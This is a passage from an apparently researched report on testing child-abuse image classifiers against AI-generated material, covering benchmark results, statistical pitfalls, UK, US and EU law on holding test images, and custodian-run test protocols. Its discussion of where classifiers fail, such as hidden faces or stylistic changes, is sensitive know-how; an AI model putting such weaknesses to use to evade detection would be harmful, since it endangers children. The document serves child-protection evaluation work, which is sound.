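| MultiHeaded | Generated | 0.692 | 0.815 | +0.123 |
| LLaVA | General-purpose model | 0.674 | 0.866 | +0.192 |
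| InstructBLIP | General-purpose model | 0.796 | 0.757 | −0.039 |
| GPT-4V | General-purpose model | 0.866 | 0.827 | −0.039 |

Training data probably explains part of this pattern. NSFW_Detector and NudeNet were trained on real-world images and did worse on generated ones, while MultiHeaded was trained on generated images and did better on them. A CSAM classifier trained only on seized photographs is most like the first two.

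Learning from real-world images does not always lower a classifier's score on generated ones. Q16, the eighth classifier, also learned from real-world images, but it scored higher on generated images in four of the nine categories it covers and lower in the other five. Broad pretraining didn't prevent a drop for NSFW_Detector, which uses CLIP. Its score fell about twice as much as that of NudeNet, which started without a pretrained network, although NSFW_Detector remained more accurate.

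Qu and colleagues noticed that many of the misclassified generated images had an unusual style or layout, so they tested those two features separately. They started with real images that the classifiers had judged correctly, made versions with a different style or layout, and discarded any whose content had changed. This left 17 originals and 153 variants. The three classifiers they tested generally made more mistakes as the changes grew.

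Because the content stayed the same, this test is better evidence than the main comparison that an image's appearance affects how it is classified. But the classifiers had classified every original correctly, so the test could not show any improvement in accuracy. The changes in style were also much larger than the difference between a photograph and a realistic generated image, and nearly all the AI-generated CSAM that the IWF records is realistic.

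### Other explanations for the differences

F1 depends on how many of the test images are unsafe. If $\pi$ is now the share of unsafe images in the test, $r$ the recall and $f$ the false-positive rate, then

$$F_1=\frac{2r\pi}{(1+r)\pi+f(1-\pi)}.$$

A classifier with a recall of 0.80 and a false-positive rate of 0.10 would score 0.83 if 45% of the images were unsafe, but only 0.73 if 20% were. This drop is as large as SD_Filter's, even though the classifier's recall and false-positive rate stay the same. Across all 11 categories of UnsafeBench, 36% of the real-world images and 44% of the generated ones were unsafe. This difference alone would slightly raise the scores on generated images, but the shares within the sexual category may have differed more, or in the other direction.

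However, the share of unsafe images can't explain the whole pattern. Changing that share alone would move every classifier's F1 in the same direction, but two scores rose and five fell. At least some of the classifiers must have had a different recall or false-positive rate on the two groups.

F1 alone does not show whether recall or the false-positive rate changed. Suppose that 40% of the images in each group were unsafe. SD_Filter's scores would then be consistent with recall falling from 0.82 to 0.66 while the false-positive rate stayed at 0.10. They would be equally consistent with the false-positive rate rising from 0.10 to 0.29 while recall stayed at 0.82.

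The two groups also differed in content. The search terms were the same, but LAION-5B contains whatever people put on web pages, including drawings, while Lexica contains pictures that people chose to generate and share. The researchers dropped 29% of the Lexica results as impossible to classify, compared with 13% of the LAION-5B results. If the dropped images were also hard for software to classify, removing more of them from the generated group made that group look easier than it was.

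The researchers often disagreed about which images were unsafe. Their Fleiss' kappa was 0.47, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Even an excellent classifier would therefore be marked wrong when it disagreed with a doubtful majority vote. Agreement was nearly the same for real-world images (0.49) and generated ones (0.46), so labeling disagreement alone is unlikely to explain the differences in results between the two.

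Finally, the generated images in UnsafeBench are old. Qu and colleagues found them noisier and more complex than the real-world images, and generators have improved greatly since. In *We are not able to identify AI-generated images*, Pavão (2025) asked 165 people to tell photographs from carefully chosen Midjourney pictures, and they were right 54% of the time, barely better than guessing. A classifier might find newer images easier because they look more like photographs. But current generators still leave traces that software can detect, so images that look real to people won't necessarily be easier for a classifier.

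### Benchmarks from 2025 and 2026

Later work reports some separate results for real and generated images, but the comparison is no cleaner. *T2ISafety* (2025) tested 11 image-safety models on SMID, a set of real images, and UnsafeDiff, a set of images from four generators. Seven models scored lower on UnsafeDiff than on SMID, and four scored higher. The table shows four of the models that scored lower and three of those that scored higher. It omits LlavaNext, which scored higher on UnsafeDiff but did poorly on both sets.

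| Model | F1, real images (SMID) | F1, generated images (UnsafeDiff) |
|---|---|---|
| MultiHeaded | 0.175 | 0.942 |
| GPT-4o | 0.521 | 0.625 |
| SD_Filter | 0.263 | 0.358 |
| ImageGuard | 0.704 | 0.689 |
| LlavaGuard | 0.666 | 0.530 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.644 | 0.489 |
| Idefics2 | 0.700 | 0.325 |

These differences are larger than those in UnsafeBench, but they are weaker evidence about appearance. SMID consists of pictures that people rated for how moral they seemed, and the test left out those with middling ratings, which are probably the hardest to classify. UnsafeDiff was built for a different purpose and shows different things. MultiHeaded's score of 0.942 also comes from its own developers' data.

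Qu and colleagues trained their own classifier on both halves of UnsafeBench, and it scored 0.844 on images they had held back. It scored only 0.675 on 800 generated images from another collection, though this was still better than GPT-4V's 0.577. Because a classifier can do worse on images from unfamiliar sources, a developer who adds generated images to the training data needs to test on images from other sources too.

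For *SafeVision*, Xu, Pan and colleagues (2025) assembled a test set of 650 real images and 2,213 generated ones, some from the newer generators Flux and Janus Pro. Their model's overall accuracy of 91.3% combines the two groups, so it doesn't show whether the model did better on real or generated images. That accuracy implies about 249 mistakes. If all of them were on generated images, accuracy would be 89% on those and 100% on real images. If all were on real images, it would be 100% on generated images and 62% on real ones.

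The largest recent test, *No Safe Dose* (2026), ran four image-safety models on 1.5 million real web photographs. It measured how often the models agreed, not whether they were right. Each model flagged between 0.94% and 3.38% of the photographs, and all four passed the same 93.9%. The models agreed much less on generated images.

That could mean generated images are harder for the models to classify, but the photographs may just have been easier. At least one model flagged 6.1% of the photographs, and the four individual rates add up to only 6.6%, so more than nine in ten of the flagged photographs must have been flagged by just one model. The models agreed mostly by leaving harmless photographs unflagged, and they rarely flagged the same ones. A generated set with more borderline pictures would produce more disagreement even if the models handled both kinds of image equally well.

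Other recent studies test only generated images. In *When Understanding Becomes a Risk* (2026), two people labelled 400 generated images as safe or unsafe, and three classifiers agreed with their labels 59.0%, 73.5% and 89.2% of the time. The 30-point gap between the best and worst classifiers is far larger than most of the changes between real-world and generated images in UnsafeBench.

*Going PLACES* (2026) reports that ShieldGemma 2, a recent moderation model, rated as safe 55.5% of the generated images that participants in the Global South had marked as harmful. It was worst at detecting sexually explicit images. Some of the other images may have shown harms outside the three categories the researchers used, so 55.5% may not be the model's true miss rate. The test included no matching photographs, so it does not show whether the model would have missed as many of those.

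*FVH-Bench* (2026) uses 11 current generators and measures recall and the false-positive rate separately, which avoids the problems with F1. If a test like this also included photographs with the same range of content, it would estimate the gap in recall between lawful photographs and lawful generated images much better than UnsafeBench can.

### Testing one component at a time

The sexual category of UnsafeBench tests one component of a CSAM system, the recognition of explicit content. Results for this component may be improving. *Bias at the End of the Score* (2026) describes a newer adult-content classifier from Freepik as more accurate than other public ones, especially on generated images. A CSAM system that uses it might have a smaller gap in accuracy between photographs and generated images than one that uses NudeNet.

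Tests on adult content leave out everything that distinguishes CSAM from adult pornography. Gutfeter and colleagues accept that some concepts transfer from models trained on adult pornography, but believe this approach is incomplete.

A second component recognises children. For *A Manually Annotated Image-Caption Dataset for Detecting Children in the Wild*, Kireev, Meier and colleagues (2025) labelled 10,000 ordinary web pictures, including drawings, statues and people whose faces are not visible. The annotators judged whether anyone in the picture looked under 18, without checking the person's real age. Their agreement was about 0.98 on a similar scale, so these labels are far more reliable than labels for "unsafe".

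Amazon's commercial face-analysis tool found 64.1% of the pictures that showed a child and wrongly flagged 5.1% of the others. Combining it with a language model that read the captions raised these figures to 75.3% and 8.2%. The face tool missed some children whose faces were hidden or only partly visible. Creţu, Kireev and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation*, later tested more than 20 methods, and the best detected 94% of children.

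Neither figure measures the gap in recall between photographs and generated images. To measure it, an evaluator could add ordinary generated pictures of children and adults to the test, label them by apparent age in the same way, and report results for photographs and generated images separately. The evaluator would also need to report results for pictures with hidden faces separately, because a difference in how often faces are visible would otherwise look like an effect of the generator.

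Age estimation gives a finer measure than yes-or-no classification. Novikov and colleagues tested age estimators on ordinary generated portraits and found an average error across all ages of 3.0 to 5.3 years, depending on the estimator and the generator. Some of that error may come from the generators rather than the estimators.

Comparing two estimators on the same portraits helps to separate these causes. On portraits from Flux, the estimator studied most closely was wrong by more than 11 years for at most 5% of faces in each direction. The other made errors this large for more than 8–10% of faces in each direction. This difference must come from the estimators, but both could still share an error that only human judgements of apparent age would reveal.

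Average errors can also hide differences between groups. On Flux images, the first estimator overestimated age by an average of 2.2 years for males and 0.7 years for females. Novikov and colleagues report that such biases were larger on generated faces than on real ones, but they give no matching figures for photographs, so the size of the change is unknown. The portraits also each show a single face looking at the camera, which is easier to assess than a small or partly hidden face in a larger scene.

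### Harmless combinations

Testing components separately cannot show whether a system recognises them together. Suppose that a system flags an image only if one component detects explicit content and another detects a child. If the components succeed on shares $a$ and $b$ of the target images, the system's recall $r$ must satisfy

$$\max(0,\,a+b-1)\le r\le\min(a,b).$$

If the two components detect 95% and 90% on photographs, their combined recall is between 85% and 90%. If both detect 85% on generated images, their combined recall is between 70% and 85%. The recall gap could then be anything from zero to 20 points. It would be about 13 points if the components' errors were independent, but a blurred image might easily cause both to fail.

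Tests on a harmless combination of features can supply part of the missing evidence. Creţu and colleagues, studying a different question, used "a child wearing glasses" as an ethical stand-in for CSAM. An evaluator could train a classifier to find that combination in photographs, then measure its recall on generated pictures of children wearing glasses. The test should also include pictures of a child without glasses beside an adult who wears them, because a system that only checks whether both features are present would wrongly flag these. Macedo Neto's system for the Brazilian police had the same weakness.

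Such a test would show whether changing the generator makes it harder for a classifier to connect two features to one person. It could not show how well a classifier recognises abuse, because glasses are a small object that looks much the same on a person of any age, while recognising abuse can depend on the people, how they relate to one another and their surroundings.

### How far the results carry over

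The closest check on substitutes comes from tests that moved from public to police photographs. Coelho and colleagues compared their model for recognising indoor scenes, such as bedrooms and bathrooms, with an earlier model for the same task.

| Model | Accuracy on public photographs | Balanced accuracy on police images |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier model | 71.6% | 36.7% |
| Coelho and colleagues' model | 69.25% | 43.43% |

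The model that did slightly better on the public images did worse on the police images, so anyone who had chosen a model by the public results would have chosen the wrong one. The size of the fall is only approximate, because balanced accuracy gives every type of room equal weight and the police sample had just 374 images. The new model classifies a scene by comparing it with a few labelled examples. When those examples came from the police collection instead of the public one, its accuracy on the remaining police images was 63%, although this figure does not weight the rooms equally. A few police images may therefore correct errors that a large lawful collection cannot.

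How well a substitute works also depends on which features the classifier uses. Ernesto, Caetano and colleagues (2026), in *Classifying by Proxy*, combined networks that others had trained on lawful data for tasks such as detecting nudity, estimating age and recognising scenes. Only a small final model learned from the Brazilian police benchmark. The best combination reached a balanced accuracy of 91.9% on validation images and 87.0% on separate test images. (Here, balanced accuracy is the average of recall and the share of non-target images left unflagged.)

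On the validation images, the nudity network alone reached a balanced accuracy of 90.5%, while the age and gender network reached between 52% and 59%, where guessing would give 50%. The researchers suggest that the benchmark's mix of images favours nudity detection. It contains 836 abuse images and 1,302 others, of which only 286 are adult pornography. A perfect nudity detector that ignored age would flag all 836 abuse images and, if no other image contained nudity, wrongly flag only those 286, giving a balanced accuracy of 89%.

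For this system, adult sexual content might be a fairly good substitute for CSAM when measuring a loss of recall, because the nudity network has by far the most influence on the system's decisions. It would be a poor substitute when testing a system that had to separate CSAM from large amounts of adult pornography. A police expert who examined the nudity network's features also found a dense cluster of artificial images, such as cartoons and advertisements. The network evidently represented these images differently from photographs, so the final model could learn to treat them differently too.

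Classifiers that learn directly from CSAM are harder to approximate with lawful images. Tech Policy Press' *Why AI Model Cards Are an Urgent Necessity for Child Safety* explains that they can detect images that combined nudity and age models miss, such as those where the child's face is not visible. No lawful collection contains the patterns these classifiers have learned, and the developers themselves may not know which patterns matter most.

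The results on lawful images give reason to expect that a classifier trained only on photographs will lose some recall on AI-generated images, but they don't justify subtracting ten points from its published figure. A particular classifier could even do better on AI-generated images, as happened in UnsafeBench.

An authorised custodian, an organisation with legal permission to hold or assess CSAM for a defined purpose, could test whether performance gaps between photographs and AI-generated images on lawful material predict similar gaps on CSAM. It would take several classifiers that combine a nudity component with an age component, measure each component's gap on lawful images, and then measure each whole classifier's recall gap on CSAM. If the classifiers with the largest lawful gaps also had the largest gaps on CSAM, developers could use lawful tests to find likely problems early. Testing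 one classifier would not be enough, because two gaps of similar size could have different causes.

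## What the law lets an evaluator hold and test

An authorised custodian seldom has permission for everything a test might involve. The work includes holding the abuse images, creating new ones if the existing ones are unsuitable, running the classifier on them and receiving the scores. A developer that did all four in its own office would almost certainly commit a crime, but the same test could be lawful if a police force held the images, ran the developer's software and sent back the scores.

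The UK's hotline assesses thousands of AI-generated images a year, and in 2026 Parliament created a power to protect people who test AI models for CSAM.

### The UK's three classes of image

The Protection of Children Act 1978 covers indecent photographs of anyone under 18. Since 1994 it has also covered pseudo-photographs, which are images that appear to be photographs, however they were made. The government's factsheet on child sexual abuse material, *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), classes most AI-generated images as pseudo-photographs. Drawings, cartoons and other images that do not appear to be photographs may be prohibited images under the Coroners and Justice Act 2009. A prohibited image must be pornographic and also grossly offensive or obscene, whereas a photograph need only be indecent.

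The boundary between the last two classes is blurred. Daniel Jackson, a criminal lawyer interviewed for *Legal Systems Confront A New Criminal Law Challenge* (2026), points out that it may be unclear which offence applies to a highly realistic image that is still recognisably synthetic. This is mainly a labelling problem for an evaluator, since possessing the image is likely to be an offence either way. If two custodians drew the line differently, they would have different sets of "realistic" generated images, and a classifier's recall could differ between the two sets.

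The law also decides age differently for photographs and generated images. The person in a photograph is a child if they were under 18 when it was taken. The law treats a pseudo-photograph as showing a child if that is the predominant impression it gives, even if some of the physical features are an adult's. A photograph of a 20-year-old who looks 16 is therefore not CSAM, but a generated image of someone who looks the same could be. An evaluator who labels generated images by apparent age, as analysts have to, is also applying the legal test.

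### Who may hold existing images

Possessing an indecent photograph or pseudo-photograph of a child is an offence under the Criminal Justice Act 1988, though proving a legitimate reason is a defence. Making one is a separate offence with a narrower defence. Courts have held that opening or copying an image file can count as making, so an evaluator may need the narrower defence as well for almost anything done with a test set on a computer.

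That defence is in section 1B of the 1978 Act, *Exception for criminal proceedings, investigations etc*. The defendant must prove that making the image was necessary to prevent, detect or investigate crime, or for criminal proceedings. A separate provision covers the intelligence services, and the *Online Safety Act 2023* added one for Ofcom.

Police forces fit the exception most easily, because a force that tests a tool for finding new abuse images is plainly trying to detect crime.

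No statute specifically permits the IWF to hold CSAM. It relies on the same exception and on a memorandum in which the Crown Prosecution Service and police chiefs explain how they will treat people who handle such images to combat them. The memorandum guides prosecutors but does not grant immunity. It makes the IWF's daily work of finding, assessing and reporting images fairly secure. Using the images to test a company's classifier is less familiar, and the IWF would have a stronger case if the results helped somebody detect abuse than if they only appeared in an advertisement.

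Academics have a much weaker position. In *Atkins v Director of Public Prosecutions* (2000), the High Court accepted that research could be a legitimate reason for possession but told courts to be sceptical. One question was whether a genuine researcher had no alternative to possessing the images. An academic who wants to measure a classifier's recall usually has an alternative, because a custodian could run the test and report the results. A legitimate reason is also not a defence to making an image, so the researcher would still have to satisfy section 1B.

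Platforms receive CSAM when users upload it, and they need to handle it to remove and report it. From early 2027, if Parliament approves, Ofcom plans to require certain services to use automated tools to identify previously unknown CSAM, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *Ofcom raises the bar on tackling child sexual abuse material*. A duty to run a classifier on uploads would not by itself let a platform keep the flagged images as a test collection. Developers with no users of their own have no uploads to remove or report, so they lack even this limited reason to hold CSAM, unless they are working for a police force or hotline.

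Ofcom's provision extends to people whom Ofcom engages or who assist with its online safety functions, and accrediting detection technology is arguably one of those functions. Ofcom could therefore probably commission an independent test on real and generated CSAM without a change in the law, although it has preferred to audit developers' own evidence.

### The technology testing defence

Custodians that already hold suitable generated images do not need to create more. AI developers, however, want to know whether their models can produce CSAM, and they could commit an offence if a test produced any. A speaker in the House of Lords made this point in Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2025), as did the IWF's *AI imagery getting more 'extreme' as IWF welcomes new rules* (2025). *Our approach to tackling AI-generated child sexual abuse material*, from the AI Security Institute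 (AISI), a UK government body, goes further and describes creating or possessing CSAM as illegal in all contexts. That overstates the law, because the 1978 Act contains exceptions, but they were not written with AI developers in mind.

The government's answer is now section 111 of the Crime and Policing Act 2026. It lets the Secretary of State make regulations that give authorised people a defence while they carry out "technology testing activities". These are activities in the course of, or in connection with, testing technology for one of two purposes:

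- investigating whether somebody may have made or adapted the technology to create prohibited material, or to help create it
- testing whether anyone could use the technology in either of those ways.

"Prohibited material" here means anything that could give rise to an offence listed in section 112, including making, distributing and possessing indecent photographs of children. The term is much broader than "prohibited images" in the 2009 Act.

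An ordinary test of a content classifier doesn't fit either purpose. A classifier scores images and doesn't create them, and an evaluator who measures its recall is not trying to find out whether anyone could use it to create CSAM. The section's history supports this reading. The Home Office's *Delegated powers memorandum* (2025) explains the power almost entirely in terms of testing what AI models can produce. A letter the Home Office minister sent to the opposition on the same day, *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments* (Hanson, 2025), describes it the same way.

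The section probably does cover one kind of classifier, the filter that many image generators use to check each picture before the user sees it. To learn whether anyone could use the whole product to create CSAM, a tester has to measure how often the filter fails, which means measuring its recall on generated images. According to the memorandum, developers cannot currently "identify when safeguards fail", and an output filter is a safeguard. Even running the filter separately might count as an activity "in connection with" testing the generator.

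The result would apply only to the images that one product generated in response to the testers' requests. Those images could differ a lot from the ones that hotlines find, which come from many generators and often show known victims. A tester who kept the images to evaluate a platform's unrelated classifier would also be acting outside both purposes. Unlike an earlier version of the power, section 111 does not expressly mention retaining information in connection with a test, although its general wording might still allow some retention.

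Section 112 lets ministers change the list of offences by regulation, but neither section lets them change the defence's two purposes. A defence for tests of content classifiers would therefore probably need a new Act, unless the evaluator could rely on section 1B.

Section 111 has been in force since 29 June 2026, but it only creates a power to make regulations. A tester has no protection until both Houses of Parliament have approved the regulations and the Secretary of State has authorised that tester. Parliament votes on the regulations but not on individual authorisations. The regulations can attach conditions and fees to an authorisation and make breaching a condition an offence punishable by a fine.

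The press release *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* (2025) mentions AI developers and charities such as the IWF as possible testers. AISI expects the government to authorise only a small number of organisations, and plans to help design the conditions with experts from industry, child protection, policing and universities. Neither document, nor the May 2026 factsheet, names an organisation that already has authorisation.

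An evaluator without authorisation should not generate CSAM to fill gaps in a test set, because doing so would normally be an offence under the 1978 Act. Adapting a model for the purpose would also fall under section 72 of the 2026 Act, *Child sexual abuse image-generators*, which makes it a crime to make, adapt, possess or supply a tool for creating such images, with a maximum sentence of five years. Section 72 was not yet in force in July 2026. The Scottish equivalent in the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) provides a defence for people acting to prevent, detect or investigate crime, and another for Ofcom and those assisting it.

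### Sending the software to the images

A developer can avoid holding CSAM by sending its classifier to a custodian, as researchers did in the Polish and Brazilian studies. The custodian's staff then make whatever copies the software needs, so the custodian must have the legal basis for the test. Section 1B's "necessary" requirement is strict. A police force choosing between two classifiers for its own investigations could meet it more easily than a force testing one for a university.

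Remote access is legally riskier for the developer. An engineer who logs in to the custodian's server and can open the files might count as making or possessing the images, even if no file leaves the building.

Receiving scores is the safest of the four acts, because a score is a number between 0 and 1, not an image. The 1978 Act treats stored data as a photograph if someone can convert it into one, so thumbnails clearly count. The status of the lists of features inside a network is less certain, because software can sometimes reconstruct a recognisable picture from them. A cautious custodian would therefore release only scores and labels.

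With each image's score, provenance label, severity and apparent age, an outsider can do nearly all of the analysis described earlier, including calculating recall at any threshold and separating the composition effect from the appearance effect. An outsider can do neither if the custodian releases only the total number of images flagged.

The table gives the likeliest position of each body in the UK.

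| | Hold existing CSAM | Create new CSAM | Run a classifier on another body's CSAM | Receive only scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Police | Yes, to prevent, detect or investigate crime | Only if necessary for the same purposes | Yes, for the same purposes | Yes |
| Hotline (IWF) | Yes, for its work against CSAM | Only with authorisation to test a generator | Probably, if the test helps to detect abuse | Yes |
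| Platforms | For removal and reporting | Only with authorisation to test a generator | Only by sending software to the holder | Yes |
| Developers | Only when working for a body with its own legal basis | Only with authorisation to test a generator | Only by sending software to the holder | Yes |
| Academics | Very doubtful | Only with authorisation to test a generator | Only by sending software to the holder | Yes |

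### Adult images that look younger

Lawful substitutes have become harder to assemble in England and Wales. Since 6 November 2026, it has been an offence under section 107 of the Crime and Policing Act to possess or publish certain pornography in which a person is, or is pretending to be, under 16. The maximum sentences are three years for possession and five for publication (Ministry of Justice, *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, 2026). Jill Powell of the training organisation SAFEcic reports that the Ministry of Justice has since confirmed that the section is in force (*MOJ circular*, 2026).

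The offence applies only if a reasonable person seeing the image would think that it realistically shows sexual activity between at least two real people, and that at least one of them is, or is pretending to be, under 16. An image of an adult who is not pretending to be younger could still be covered, for example if a reasonable person would take a 19-year-old for a 15-year-old.

The law firm PCB Byrne explains in *The Crime And Policing Act 2026* (2026) that generated pictures can also be covered if the people in them look real. If such a picture gives the impression of a child, the more serious offences in the 1978 Act are likely to apply too. Unlike section 107, those offences cover people who appear to be 16 or 17.

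The reasonable person also considers information associated with the image, which for possession means information the holder has. A reliable record that a performer was 24 might keep an image outside the offence, while a caption or search tag describing the performer as a schoolchild might bring it within. Researchers often collect pornography from the web together with its captions, so the text in a dataset could matter as much as the pictures.

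The law also applies to old collections. The Ministry of Justice treats possession as a continuing act and told people to delete any covered images before 6 November. A laboratory in England or Wales that downloaded a set of adult pornography years ago would need to recheck it, because it may contain images that were lawful then but are now covered.

A holder can still claim a legitimate reason, and only the Director of Public Prosecutions can approve a prosecution. Testing a child-protection tool seems like a legitimate reason, but the holder would have to prove it. The technology testing defence would not help, because section 112 lists two other pornography offences from the same 2008 Act but not the one that section 107 added. Ministers could add that offence by regulation.

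If evaluators respond by removing every image of a youthful-looking adult, their tests will lose the non-target images that are hardest to classify. Suppose that 2% of the adult pornography on a platform shows people who look under 16, and that a classifier wrongly flags 20% of those images but only 0.1% of the rest. Its false-positive rate on adult pornography is then about 0.5%. Testing it without the 2% would give a rate of 0.1%, a fifth of the true figure.

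An evaluator can get some of the missing information from ordinary portraits of adults of known age, since section 107 covers only pornography. Testing on those portraits would measure how often an age estimator mistakes a young adult for a child, but not how a classifier trained directly on CSAM would score pornography featuring the same adults. Only a body with a secure legal basis should run that second test.

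### United States

US federal law bans knowingly possessing three kinds of images showing sexually explicit conduct by anyone under 18: those made using a real minor, computer-generated images indistinguishable from those of a real minor, and images altered so that an identifiable minor appears in them. For the second kind, defendants can escape conviction by proving that nobody used an actual minor to make the image. Congress wrote this rule after the Supreme Court held in *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002) that it could not ban virtual images that involved no real child and were not obscene.

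The rule gives an evaluator little protection. A hotline's generated images include altered photographs and images of known victims, and even for an apparently invented child, the evaluator would have to prove that no real child was involved. Section 1466A of the federal criminal code separately bans obscene depictions of child sexual abuse, whether or not the child exists. In 2025 a federal judge in Wisconsin dismissed a charge under that section in *United States v. Anderegg*, because the Constitution protects the private possession of obscene material at home. The government appealed. That protection covers people in their homes, so a company could not safely rely on it to hold such images in a test laboratory.

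The possession law has no defence for research or software testing. It does have a defence for a person who holds fewer than three images and promptly destroys them or reports them to the authorities. This may protect somebody who comes across an image by accident, but it does not cover an evaluator who needs 400 images to estimate recall.

Legal duties bring some online providers closer to being custodians. A provider that knows of apparent CSAM on its service must report it to NCMEC, but has no general duty to search for it. Under the REPORT Act of 2024, the provider must preserve the reported material for a year, up from 90 days. It may keep the material longer to reduce the spread of online child sexual exploitation.

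A provider could argue that testing its classifier on this material serves that purpose, because a better classifier would find more abuse. The argument is reasonable but might not hold up, because the law protects providers from most claims over reporting and preserving CSAM but does not mention classifier tests. The sample would also be biased if the provider's own classifier had found much of it, since the images the classifier missed would be absent and measured recall would be too high.

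Providers cannot fill that gap with NCMEC's images, because federal law lets NCMEC give them hashes and similar identifiers to help stop abuse, but not the images themselves. A content classifier can't be tested on hashes alone, so an outside developer or academic would do best to send the classifier to NCMEC or a law-enforcement agency and ask for the scores.

### European Union

In the EU, the 2011 directive on child sexual abuse sets minimum rules that each member state writes into its own criminal law. It covers realistic images of a child as well as images of real children. The duty to punish possession applies only when somebody acts "without right". According to the preamble, this leaves room for national defences, such as those for material with a scientific purpose, possession by authorities investigating crime, and the work of hotlines. The directive does not itself authorise any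 of these activities, so a test that is lawful in one member state may be a crime in another.

In February 2024 the European Commission proposed a replacement, the recast directive, which would state more explicitly that the offences cover AI-generated material. It would also protect organisations that work against child sexual abuse in the public interest, provided that a national authority has authorised them and they keep to the terms of the authorisation. That could give hotlines a firmer legal basis than the preamble does. A hotline could presumably test classifiers only if its authorisation allowed it.

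The member states' governments agreed their negotiating position in December 2024, and the European Parliament adopted its own in June 2025. Even after the two sides agree on a text, member states need time to write it into national law. Until then, an evaluator has to work with existing national rules.

In *Criminal Liability of Generative Artificial Intelligence Providers* (Mojica-Hanke, Goger and colleagues, 2026), a team that included prosecutors and computer scientists found that researchers and developers responsible for an AI model could be liable under German law for assisting a user who generates CSAM with it, if those researchers or developers acted with at least conditional intent. Only individuals can commit crimes under German law, so the risk would fall on a person and not on the company or university.

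A different part of the German Criminal Code matters more for classifier tests, which Mojica-Hanke and colleagues did not examine. Section 184b exempts possession that serves only to fulfil state tasks, official or professional duties, or tasks under an agreement with a competent public authority. The last of these could suit a classifier test well, because a police force could define the work in a written agreement with a developer or university. The exemption does not cover producing new images, so the test would have to use images the police already had.

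## Testing inside organisations that may hold the material

A developer can find out how well its classifier detects AI-generated CSAM without holding any if an authorised custodian runs the test. The developer supplies the threshold its customers use and a model that nobody may change during the test. The custodian runs the model offline on photographs and generated images that it already holds, and gives the developer only the totals that both sides agreed in advance to report. Besides legal authority, the custodian needs enough suitable images and a fair way to compare the photographs with the generated images.

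### Tests that already work this way

The Polish study followed much of this pattern. Gutfeter and colleagues had 19,266 images from the hotline but evaluated their models on only 7,688, because analysts did not have time to mark the people and body parts in the rest. One of the hotline's original categories contained fewer than 50 images, so the researchers sorted the images into three broader categories and made sure that each test set included males and females from every original category.

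Suriyakumar, Sekhari and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation without Generation*, used a similar arrangement to screen add-on files for image generators, rather than images. Some of these files adapted a generator to produce CSAM, and those files stayed with authorised organisations. The method identified all of them, but there were only 18, 34 and 74 for the three generators. Even with 18 out of 18 found, the true recall could be as low as 81%, at 95% confidence. Because of security and computing limits, the team took 4 measurements from each file in the largest group, compared with 512 in the others.

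Other projects involving police concern tools that distinguish synthetic material from real material, and don't measure how many generated abuse images a content classifier finds. The Australian Human Rights Institute's *Detecting AI-generated child sexual abuse material* describes a University of New South Wales (UNSW) project whose team includes a member of the state police. The project aims to evaluate how well neural networks can tell the two apart. It received $5,000 of seed funding in 2025, and the institute lists no results. US investigators already use a tool for distinguishing synthetic from real material, according to *DHS uses AI to detect AI-generated child abuse material* (Gülen, 2025).

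The UK came closer to setting up a regular test. Ofcom's *Technology Notices Consultation* proposed in December 2024 that tools which passed an audit should also undergo independent performance testing. The consultancy PUBLIC then examined how this might work in Ofcom's *Technology Notices Accreditation Feasibility Study* (2025). It compared three arrangements:

- An outside organisation runs the whole test.
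- Developers reach the test images through a secure connection and run their tools on their own computers.
- Ofcom hosts the images and runs every tool itself.

PUBLIC thought the third option might suit abuse images best. The second raises serious legal problems, because the images would pass through the developer's computers. The study's interviewees also preferred a secure site to cloud computing, although the law does not forbid using the cloud.

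Ofcom rejected compulsory independent testing "for now", according to MLex's *UK regulator sets out standards for online child abuse, terrorism detection tools* (2026). PUBLIC estimated that an accreditation scheme with independent tests would cost between £1.2 million and £9.3 million in its first year, compared with £233,000 to £1.8 million for audits alone. These estimates also cover terrorism content and include the cost of obtaining images and building secure facilities. A police force or hotline that already has both could presumably run a single test for much less.

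Such a body would still need staff. Kale, Portnoff and colleagues (2026), researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and Thorn, warn in *Position* that police may lack the budget or technical expertise to train detection tools and assess AI models. They write that hotlines can give other institutions limited, secure access to CSAM for building detection technology. The IWF has helped companies train safety tools for years and now offers to act as an independent auditor during AI development. If its images had been used to train a classifier, the IWF would have to leave them out of the test, and a second organisation should check the result.

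### Running the test

Before the first run, the two sides should register a dated analysis plan with an independent third party. The plan should specify the model version, the threshold, the rules for choosing images, the main comparison and the smallest difference that would matter. Otherwise a developer with results for several thresholds and dozens of subgroups could publish whichever looked best.

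The custodian also records a cryptographic hash of the model file. Comparing it with the hash of a customer's copy would show whether the developer submitted the version it sells.

Next, both sides run the model on a few hundred lawful images. If their scores differ, the custodian's computer is probably preparing the images differently, for example by using another method to shrink them. Ofcom's *Accreditation for terrorism/CSEA content detection technology* (2026) warns that developers who test their own tools could process the images or the results to make the tools look more accurate. A custodian that controls how both are processed can prevent most of this manipulation.

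The classifier should receive only the pixels of each image. *Metadata-Based Detection of Child Sexual Abuse Material* (2020) describes a classifier that achieved precision and recall above 0.90 using only file paths, the names of files and the folders that contain them. A model that could read those names might do well without analysing the images. The custodian should therefore rename the files and remove their metadata. The software should also have no network connection and write only one rounded score per image, because if its log included thumbnails, abuse images could leave the building with the results.

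Hotline images usually already have labels for severity and apparent age. To check how reliable those labels are, a second analyst should label a random sample without seeing the existing labels or the classifier's scores. Analysts should label an image as AI-generated or photographic based on its source or a police investigation, not on visible flaws.

Suriyakumar and colleagues suspected that some of the model files their method had apparently flagged by mistake really had been trained on CSAM. But if analysts recheck only the images that a classifier apparently got wrong, every correction improves its result. They should also recheck some that it apparently got right, without knowing which are which.

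Each new label requires someone to look at an abuse image again. Kale and colleagues cite evidence of harm to moderators, police and data labellers, and note that some review tools blur images. For a test of 5,000 images, reusing existing labels and checking a random tenth would cut new viewings from 5,000 to 500. Analysts should also be able to work from blurred or grey images where the labelling task allows it, take breaks, refuse the work and see a counsellor.

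The custodian should not release results for very small groups, because they might reveal something about one child's case. Withholding only those results may not be enough. If the custodian publishes results for all 400 children and for the 397 girls, anyone can work out the result for the three boys by subtraction, so the custodian would have to withhold a second figure or merge groups. This leaves out the groups about which least is known, so the custodian should keep their scores and add to them in later tests until there are enough images to report.

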